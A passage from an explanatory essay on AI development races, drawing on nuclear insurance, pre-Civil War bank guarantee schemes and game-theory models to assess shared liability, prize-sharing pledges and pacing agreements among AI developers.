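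With 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says each owner may also have to pay a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which could bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at "more than $16 billion." If an accident caused more damage than that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide further relief.

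These shares give an operator little reason to watch the others. If an accident caused $10.5 billion of harm, the second layer would have to pay $10 billion, or about $105 million for each reactor, however well or badly it was run. The owner of a single reactor pays about 1 percent of the second layer, so it would receive only about 1 percent of the financial benefit of preventing someone else's accident.

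Operators also pay nothing into the second layer beforehand. The law, as OpenJurist reproduces it, defers all or most of the premium until after an accident. Even then, according to the American Nuclear Society, the owners pay in annual installments. Private insurance, by contrast, costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year.

Congress added the second layer in 1975. The standard policy in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I* began on 1 August 1977, nearly 20 months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Trout observes that operators still built no effective system for policing themselves until after the accident. He sees this as a reason to doubt that Friedman's rule would be enough, since AI companies would also pay only after a disaster. He would make them pay premiums in advance.

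Three Mile Island changed the industry even though the second layer paid nothing. Private insurance covered the claims, which came to roughly $70 million. But the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, and operators realised that any one of them could ruin the rest. Trout describes this with a phrase from the title of Joseph Rees's history of the period, *Hostages of Each Other*.

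The operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An operator must belong to INPO to buy the mutual's insurance, and INPO's inspections now affect the premium. Trout describes the result as an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

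INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it has stronger methods. It once leaked damaging information about a plant's owner to the NRC and brought about the dismissal of the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. The NRC can revoke a plant's licence, so operators who ignore their peers risk losing their business. Without that threat, INPO's reports might have had much less effect.

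Nuclear companies sometimes had a shared interest in secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence emerged of poor practices at both companies. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle out of court, and the settlement prevented further revelations. AI developers liable for one another's disasters might also want to hide a weakness that would expose all of them to lawsuits.

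A formal safety regime also doesn't guarantee that anyone looks for problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where officials and companies followed procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". An industry's own inspectors could develop the same habit.

The American case is therefore good evidence that competitors can inspect one another, but it gives little reason to think that shared liability makes them do it. The liability came first and accomplished little. INPO followed a frightening accident, loss of public trust and the threat of much stricter regulation, and their effects are hard to separate. Most electric utilities at the time also had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by helping another operator improve its plant.

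### Banks that guaranteed each other's debts

Mutual liability has worked better where members had more at stake and more power over one another. Before the American Civil War, banks issued their own paper money, and six states set up schemes in which banks guaranteed one another's debts. In *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?* (1990), the economic historian Charles Calomiris counts the schemes in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa as successes and those in New York, Vermont and Michigan as failures.

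The successful schemes had few members, and Indiana's began with ten. If a bank failed, the others had to cover the debts that the scheme guaranteed, without the low fixed limits that New York put on such payments. The banks elected most of their supervisors or otherwise strongly influenced supervision, and the supervisors could restrict a bank's lending or close it. No member of Indiana's scheme failed in about 30 years, although more than half of the state's other banks failed in the crises of the 1850s.

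New York's scheme, which began in 1829, required each bank to contribute 0.5 percent of its capital a year until it had paid 3 percent. A bank with $200,000 of capital would have paid $1,000 a year and $6,000 in all. Each bank had little to lose if another was reckless, and little power to prevent recklessness, because state officials supervised the banks. The scheme also had far more members than Indiana's, so each bank had less reason to watch the others.

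Bank failures after the financial panic of 1837 exhausted the New York fund by the early 1840s. By then a new law allowed banks to operate outside the scheme, so sound banks could avoid paying for weak ones. Vermont's similar scheme also lost members. Michigan's began in 1836 and collapsed in the panic, before it had collected much money.

Six schemes are too few to show which condition mattered most, since the successful ones had all of them. Michigan's banks were also unlucky to face a severe crisis almost at once. The most convincing comparison is within Indiana, where members and other banks faced the same crises, although the members may have been sounder to begin with.

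Calomiris's account helps explain why the nuclear industry's second layer did so little before 1979. It had many members, capped payments and a government supervisor, so it resembled New York's scheme more than Indiana's. Like Indiana's scheme, Friedman's proposal would have few members and could impose enormous bills. But it would not by itself let the companies supervise or close one another.

### Whether AI developers could police one another

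AI developers are few enough for such a scheme. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, fewer than the number of banks that started Indiana's scheme. If one of the six caused excess harm, the other five would each bear a fifth of it on average. That gives them a much stronger reason to pay for inspections than a reactor owner has with a 1 percent share. The scheme would not cover foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts, although their accidents could harm the same victims.

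AI developers would find it much harder to monitor a rival than bankers did, who could count another bank's coins and read its loan book. Kierans and colleagues describe AI developers as highly opaque about their safety practices and testing, and warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before outsiders know about them. To monitor a developer, its rivals would need access to research that it has strong reasons to keep secret.

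Such access could affect the race, because developers in the basic model cut more corners when they know how close their rivals are, and an inspector from another laboratory would learn this. A separate inspectorate with its own staff, like INPO, could report on precautions without revealing capabilities. Developers would have to trust it not to leak, and it would need experts who understood the newest systems. Trout suggests that laboratories could lend engineers to a common insurer, as nuclear operators do, but those engineers would eventually return to competing companies.

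Developers also lack the power to discipline one another. Trout mentions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, as a possible beginning, but he thinks it is very far from being another INPO. It has no mutual insurer whose cover members need, and no regulator is ready to revoke a developer's licence on its advice. Some companies do have leverage, since Google and Amazon supply computing power to Anthropic. But if a company threatened to cut off a competitor for safety reasons, it would be hard to tell whether it was trying to eliminate that competitor. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to his law to protect genuine cooperation on safety.

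The largest difference from the successful cases is the race. An AI developer might gain the entire prize if inspectors stopped its rival, whereas a bank in one Indiana town did not take over the whole state's business if a bank in another town had to slow its lending. In the invented race with both developers liable for 0.5, the runner-up expects 0.1 if it stays behind. If it could have the leader stopped, it could win with full precautions and receive 1. The runner-up would therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate the danger the leader poses, and the leader would have a strong reason to dismiss even an honest warning.

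An independent inspectorate could hold every developer to the same minimum standard, leaving less room for such accusations. In the invented race, an enforced minimum of 0.6 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 whether or not rivals pay for each other's disasters. Shared liability might persuade companies to accept an inspectorate, but until one exists, the payments only make losing worse. A law that introduced both would avoid this problem if inspections were working before the liability took effect.

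## Whether a sharing agreement attracts new racers and can be enforced

Even if developers accepted common inspections and divided their gains, their agreement might draw new developers into the race, and a member might break it after seeing a chance to win. Payments to losers make new entrants more likely, because a company can then profit from taking part even if it has little hope of winning.

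### New racers

Suppose a company could spend $60 billion to join two others in a race for a $1 trillion prize, with a 5 percent chance of winning. It could expect to win $50 billion, so it would stay out. If the winner had to pay each of the two losers 5 percent of the prize, the company could expect $45 billion from winning and $47.5 billion from losing, a total of $92.5 billion, so it would enter. If the winner instead gave that combined 10 percent to charity, the company could expect only the $45 billion, and entering would be less attractive than without any sharing.

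A windfall clause is less likely than direct payments to attract newcomers, because the money reaches the chosen causes whether or not a newcomer takes part. But both arrangements lose much of their value if the number of racers grows for any reason. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formula to the windfall clause's base case, which has a maximum capability of 2, enmity of 0.5, half the prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.25.

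| Developers | Average risk without a clause | Average risk with half the prize pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 19% |
| 4 | 39% | 25% |

The pledge reduces the risk however many developers are racing. But if two more joined the race after the first two had signed, the risk would be 25 percent, slightly higher than the 23 percent the original two faced without the pledge. Payments to losers that reduced effective enmity by the same amount would produce the same risks, and they are more likely than the pledge to attract the two newcomers.

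These figures assume that a newcomer is as likely to be highly capable as anyone else, but a real newcomer would probably start behind. In the invented race, the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. A newcomer that stayed far behind in third place would change nothing, because the leader has to worry only about its closest rival. A newcomer halfway between the leader and the runner-up would reduce the gap to 0.1, and with half the prize pledged, the leader's safety would fall from 0.7 to 0.35.

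An agreement could pay only developers who were already racing on a certain date. That would remove the reward for joining late, but it would also look like established companies protecting themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics already complain that government intervention in AI will protect the leading firms and their profits.

### More firms and cheaper money

Newcomers also affect how every developer uses its resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives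 sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

In their model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms can expect to lose but still race, as in Tan's "suicide region". Dziuda gives the same reason for racing in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026): a firm that stayed out would suffer a catastrophe anyway.

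Here, though, new entrants can push an industry into that region. Suppose the winner gains 100 if its system is safe, and every firm loses 150 in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 30 percent, the winner gains 25 on average. If more firms join and the chance rises to 50 percent, the winner loses 25 on average, but a firm loses 75 on average if an equally careless rival wins instead.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the same critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety, because developers can put more into both precautions and speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the chance of doom.

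Several forms of risk sharing make capital cheaper. Lenders charge less if an insurer or a government covers part of a developer's losses, and a rival that buys a developer's newly issued shares, as Google did with Anthropic, supplies capital directly. The model does not cover these arrangements, but it suggests that cheaper capital could make a race safer if there are few firms and more dangerous if there are many. Cheaper capital also helps new firms start, which could push the total number past the critical point. It is unclear which side of that point today's developers are on, because nobody has measured how much safety an extra dollar buys.

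Some entrants could reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful. A private firm can have a similar influence if it convinces its rivals that it will move slowly, although in Gan's model one laboratory's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

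### Pacing without a court

A firm that slows down needs reason to believe that its rivals will not take advantage of it. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms could restrain themselves without outside enforcement. In their model, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment, while a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g below 1.

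Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at hazard rate λ. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

Racing means developing at full speed forever. Pacing means the leading firm eventually waits for the other to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as the safety threshold does. The hazard determines which of the two can be an equilibrium.

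| Hazard | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

The cutoffs come from what a firm gives up by slowing down. Racing firms advance faster than pacing ones by 1 − g. Each firm gains from its own progress (α) and loses from its rival's (β), so if both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than this, both firms are better off racing. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way, so it does this only if the hazard exceeds that amount.

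The hazard in the table is an average that accounts for the danger growing during a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, and one firm is slightly ahead. The leader's expected payoff is 0.345 per unit of its current profit if it races. If it waits for its rival to catch up, its expected payoff is 0.370 if both then pace, but 0.340 if both then race. It therefore waits only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up.

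An agreement could help most in this middle range, because both firms prefer pacing but neither wants to do it alone. Below 0.5, an agreement to pace forever could not hold, since each firm could do better by racing, whatever the other did. The public might still want them to slow down, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard, and more patient firms each make pacing easier to sustain. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing. An agreement would therefore be easier to start before the danger grows large.

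We can infer the effect of the disaster cushion from Fudenberg and Koh's model, although they do not consider insurance. If outsiders covered a fraction c of a firm's losses from a disaster, the firm would act as if the hazard were λ(1 − c) instead of λ, and the cutoffs would stay the same. At a hazard of 0.9, any cushion above about 0.44 would make racing the only possible outcome. At a hazard of 1.2, firms would not race without a cushion, but a cushion of 0.3 would lower the hazard they act on to 0.84 and make racing an equilibrium again.

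Liability would have the opposite effect. If a disaster cost each firm a fifth more than its future profits, a hazard of 0.9 would count as 1.08, which is above the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh note more generally that firms would pace more readily if they took losses to society into account.

### Hidden progress

Developers often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, so a firm may discover too late that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed delay between building a system and deploying it. Until deployment, the system earns nothing, endangers nobody, and the other firm can't see it. If the other firm discovers the cheating, it starts to race, but the cheater keeps the lead it built in secret.

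In the example above, with a hazard that stays at 0.9 whenever capabilities exceed the threshold, their formula allows pacing only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time, which is enough to build a secret lead of about 0.3. The units are arbitrary and cannot be converted into months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for an undetected cheater.

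Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. In the one-round basic race, knowing one another's capabilities made developers cut more corners, but in a continuing race they can also use the information to catch a cheater.

Tan finds that verification slows the race while research continues but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. By then, one side may be so close to winning that the threat of future racing does little to deter it.

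### Shares in a rival and the threat of racing

The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if a race would hurt the cheater. Prize sharing weakens this threat because a developer that owned part of its rival would lose less in the race, although it would also gain less by breaking the agreement.

Owning shares in a rival can make an agreement between the companies harder to enforce. Economists discovered this while studying price fixing, which society wants to prevent. Malueg (1990), in *Collusive Behavior and Partial Ownership of Rivals*, examined two companies that hold shares in each other and repeatedly decide how much to produce. If one breaks their tacit agreement to keep output low, both return to ordinary competition. Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, summarise his result as ambiguous, because shareholdings reduce the gain from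 cheating but also weaken the competition that punishes it, and either effect can be larger.

Gilo and his co-authors find that a larger stake in a rival never makes collusion harder. In their model, companies sell identical products and compete on price, so once an agreement fails, prices drop to cost and profits to zero, however many shares the companies own in each other. Owning shares in a rival therefore reduces the gain from cheating without softening the punishment. Two companies without shares in each other can keep prices high if they value next year's profit at least 50 percent as much as this year's. If each holds 25 percent of the other, 37.5 percent is enough.

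Gilo and colleagues argue that the smaller gain from cheating probably matters more in practice too, because companies would otherwise have no reason to buy shares in rivals. That argument is weak for AI because Google and Amazon also invest in rivals to hedge their own AI work and to sell computing power.

An experiment by Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) supports the price-competition model. Participants set prices for companies, and when they faced the same competitors repeatedly, those whose companies held equal stakes in each other colluded more than those whose companies held none. However, the experiment used the kind of market in which theory predicts that shares help collusion, so it did not test the markets where Malueg's softer punishment could matter.

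The invented race shows how the two effects compare for AI developers. Suppose the same two developers race every year for a new prize, and a disaster destroys only that year's prize. Both agree to take full precautions, and the runner-up agrees to stay in second place. If the runner-up cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and takes the lead, it gains once, but both return to ordinary racing from then on. The last column shows how much the runner-up must value next year's payoff, relative to this year's, to keep the agreement.

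| Arrangement | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later year | Minimum value of next year's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Owners exchange 25% of their shares | 0.08 | 0.19 | 29% |
| Disaster cushion of 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 71% |

The share exchange makes the agreement easier to keep because it reduces the gain from cheating much more than it reduces the punishment, which falls from 0.30 to 0.19. In this example, the required value equals effective enmity whatever the capability gap, so a windfall pledge that reduced effective enmity by the same amount would help just as much.

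Malueg's problem would arise only if the exchange calmed the later races far more than the model predicts. In the model, the runner-up gets 0.44 in each of those races, and that figure would have to exceed 0.55 for the exchange to make the agreement weaker than it is with no sharing. Even then, the softer punishment would make the race less dangerous for everyone if the agreement failed.

The cushion has no such advantage. It makes cheating more attractive and the later races less bad for the runner-up, even though those races are more dangerous. With a cushion of 0.5 or more, the agreement would fail however much the developers cared about future years.

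Adding members makes an agreement harder to sustain. In the price-competition model, n companies without shares in each other can collude only if they value a dollar of profit next year at 1 − 1/n of a dollar today or more. That minimum is 50 percent for two companies, 75 percent for four and 83 percent for six. It rises because each member of a larger group gets a smaller share of the market by cooperating, and so has more to gain by cheating.

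Whether a new shareholding helps also depends on which companies are involved. Gilo and colleagues call the company with the most to gain from cheating the "maverick". They show that a new stake makes collusion easier if every company already owns part of some rival, the maverick has a direct or indirect stake in the buyer, and the company it is buying into is not itself a maverick. Otherwise, the new stake has no effect. So if even one AI developer has no stake in any rival, new shareholdings among the others might not make a shared agreement easier to keep.

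### Sharing technology instead of money

Payments are hard to rely on when no court can enforce them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that a leading state could share technology with a laggard, which in return would stop trying to build the most powerful kind of AI. The model is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy without building weapons.

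In each period, two states each decide whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

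The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new systems. The technology the leader passes on is also safer, because the leader has already used it and found its faults.

Promising the laggard money to stop racing can fail where this bargain succeeds. Suppose the laggard would give up if it fell five discoveries behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that is four behind knows the payments are about to end, so it prefers to race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying even earlier, which gives a laggard that is three behind the same reason to race, and so on back to the beginning. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

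Sharing technology avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to resume the race stays as strong as on the first day and gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, sharing technology can work where payments would fail. Quick discoveries would soon widen the gap under a payment scheme, while a long wait for transformative AI gives both sides many years of benefit from sharing.

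When discoveries are rare, payments can last long enough to be credible, and in some cases only payments work. Unlike rival states, companies in the same country can also sign a contract or exchange shares, and a court can enforce the agreement against the leader even after the laggard can no longer race.

The size of the gap matters too. In one example, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and if the gap is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". If the harm from losing the race is reduced from 4 to 1, no gap works, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make this bargain easier to reach, although they make the basic race more dangerous.

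The bargain can hold despite some secrecy. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still comply when transformative AI is distant or accidents are likely, since an accident would reveal its research. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. But a leader that had found nothing new for a while might have nothing to hand over, and the laggard couldn't tell whether it was unlucky or cheating.

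Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build them within a decade. The final treaty promised these countries help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

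Scholars disagree about how much of that restraint came from the bargain. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some studies link civilian nuclear assistance to a higher chance of a country seeking nuclear weapons, and that military alliances also discouraged countries from building them. Swango, a historian they cite, denies that the United States meant the treaty as an exchange. A bargain over AI could also be harder to sustain than the nuclear one. The laggard must accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first, and the leader keeps the final discovery. After that, the laggard cannot resume the race or punish a leader that abuses its victory.

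### The rival outside the agreement

A pledge can still lower the chance of disaster if one developer refuses to sign, though it may lower it by less. Suppose the other developers in the invented race pledge half their winnings, at a donation enmity of 0.25, whether or not everyone joins. Without any pledge, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With the pledge, it is 53 percent if the leader refuses to sign, 47 percent if the runner-up refuses, and 30 percent if the developer that refuses is too far behind to matter, the same as if everyone had signed.

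When the outsider is the runner-up, this benefit depends on its view of the donations. If it disliked the causes as much as it disliked the leader's victory, the chance of disaster would return to 60 percent. A foreign government might well dislike causes chosen by an American company that much. The pledge would also lapse if the signatories had used an assurance contract, under which nobody owes anything unless everyone signs.

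Some people conclude that restraint at home is pointless while a foreign state is racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that hope for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". Fudenberg and Koh's model, which they think might apply to the United States and China, gives this view some support. A country facing a rival that always races gains by slowing down only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

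But the argument assumes that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, arguing that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. It adds that racers may overestimate what they stand to gain. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same rival might race or pace depending on what it expects from the other side, so its current behaviour is weak evidence of how it would respond to a credible offer.

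States would need a way to enforce such an offer between them. Money is poorly suited to this, for the reasons Stafford and Trager give, and neither state's courts could bind the other. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals that rely on the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Unlike a return to racing, carrying out such a threat would not automatically make AI development more dangerous, but it could start another kind of conflict.

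Domestic companies might still be able to agree among themselves while a foreign rival races, if they are far enough ahead of it. In the invented race, a domestic leader can take full precautions if it leads the foreign runner-up by 0.5 or more. If its lead is smaller, an agreement that slowed all the domestic companies could let the foreign rival overtake them.

### A leader that expects to win

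In the base case with two developers, if each pledges half the prize, the winner loses on average only about a tenth of what the loser gains. A developer that knew nothing about the gap would therefore expect to gain by signing unless it put its chance of winning above about 91 percent, so ordinary overconfidence would not be enough to keep it out. A developer that feels sure of winning may still see any sharing agreement as a gift to its competitors.

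But a leader that knows its gap is large enough for full safety would still refuse. Similarly, in some cases in Stafford and Trager's model, sharing requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead then stops sharing because it would almost certainly win the race that followed.

Even this leader can have a reason to share, because the laggard might cause an accident. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader prefers to keep the laggard out of research, however far behind it is, if the laggard's accidents would do enough damage. The basic race leaves this reason out because in it a losing developer's system never harms anyone. A leader might also support rules that bind everyone because, as UChicago Harris explains, common limits reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. But a leader that believed nobody could catch it would feel little of that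 pressure, so the fear of a rival's accident is probably its stronger reason.
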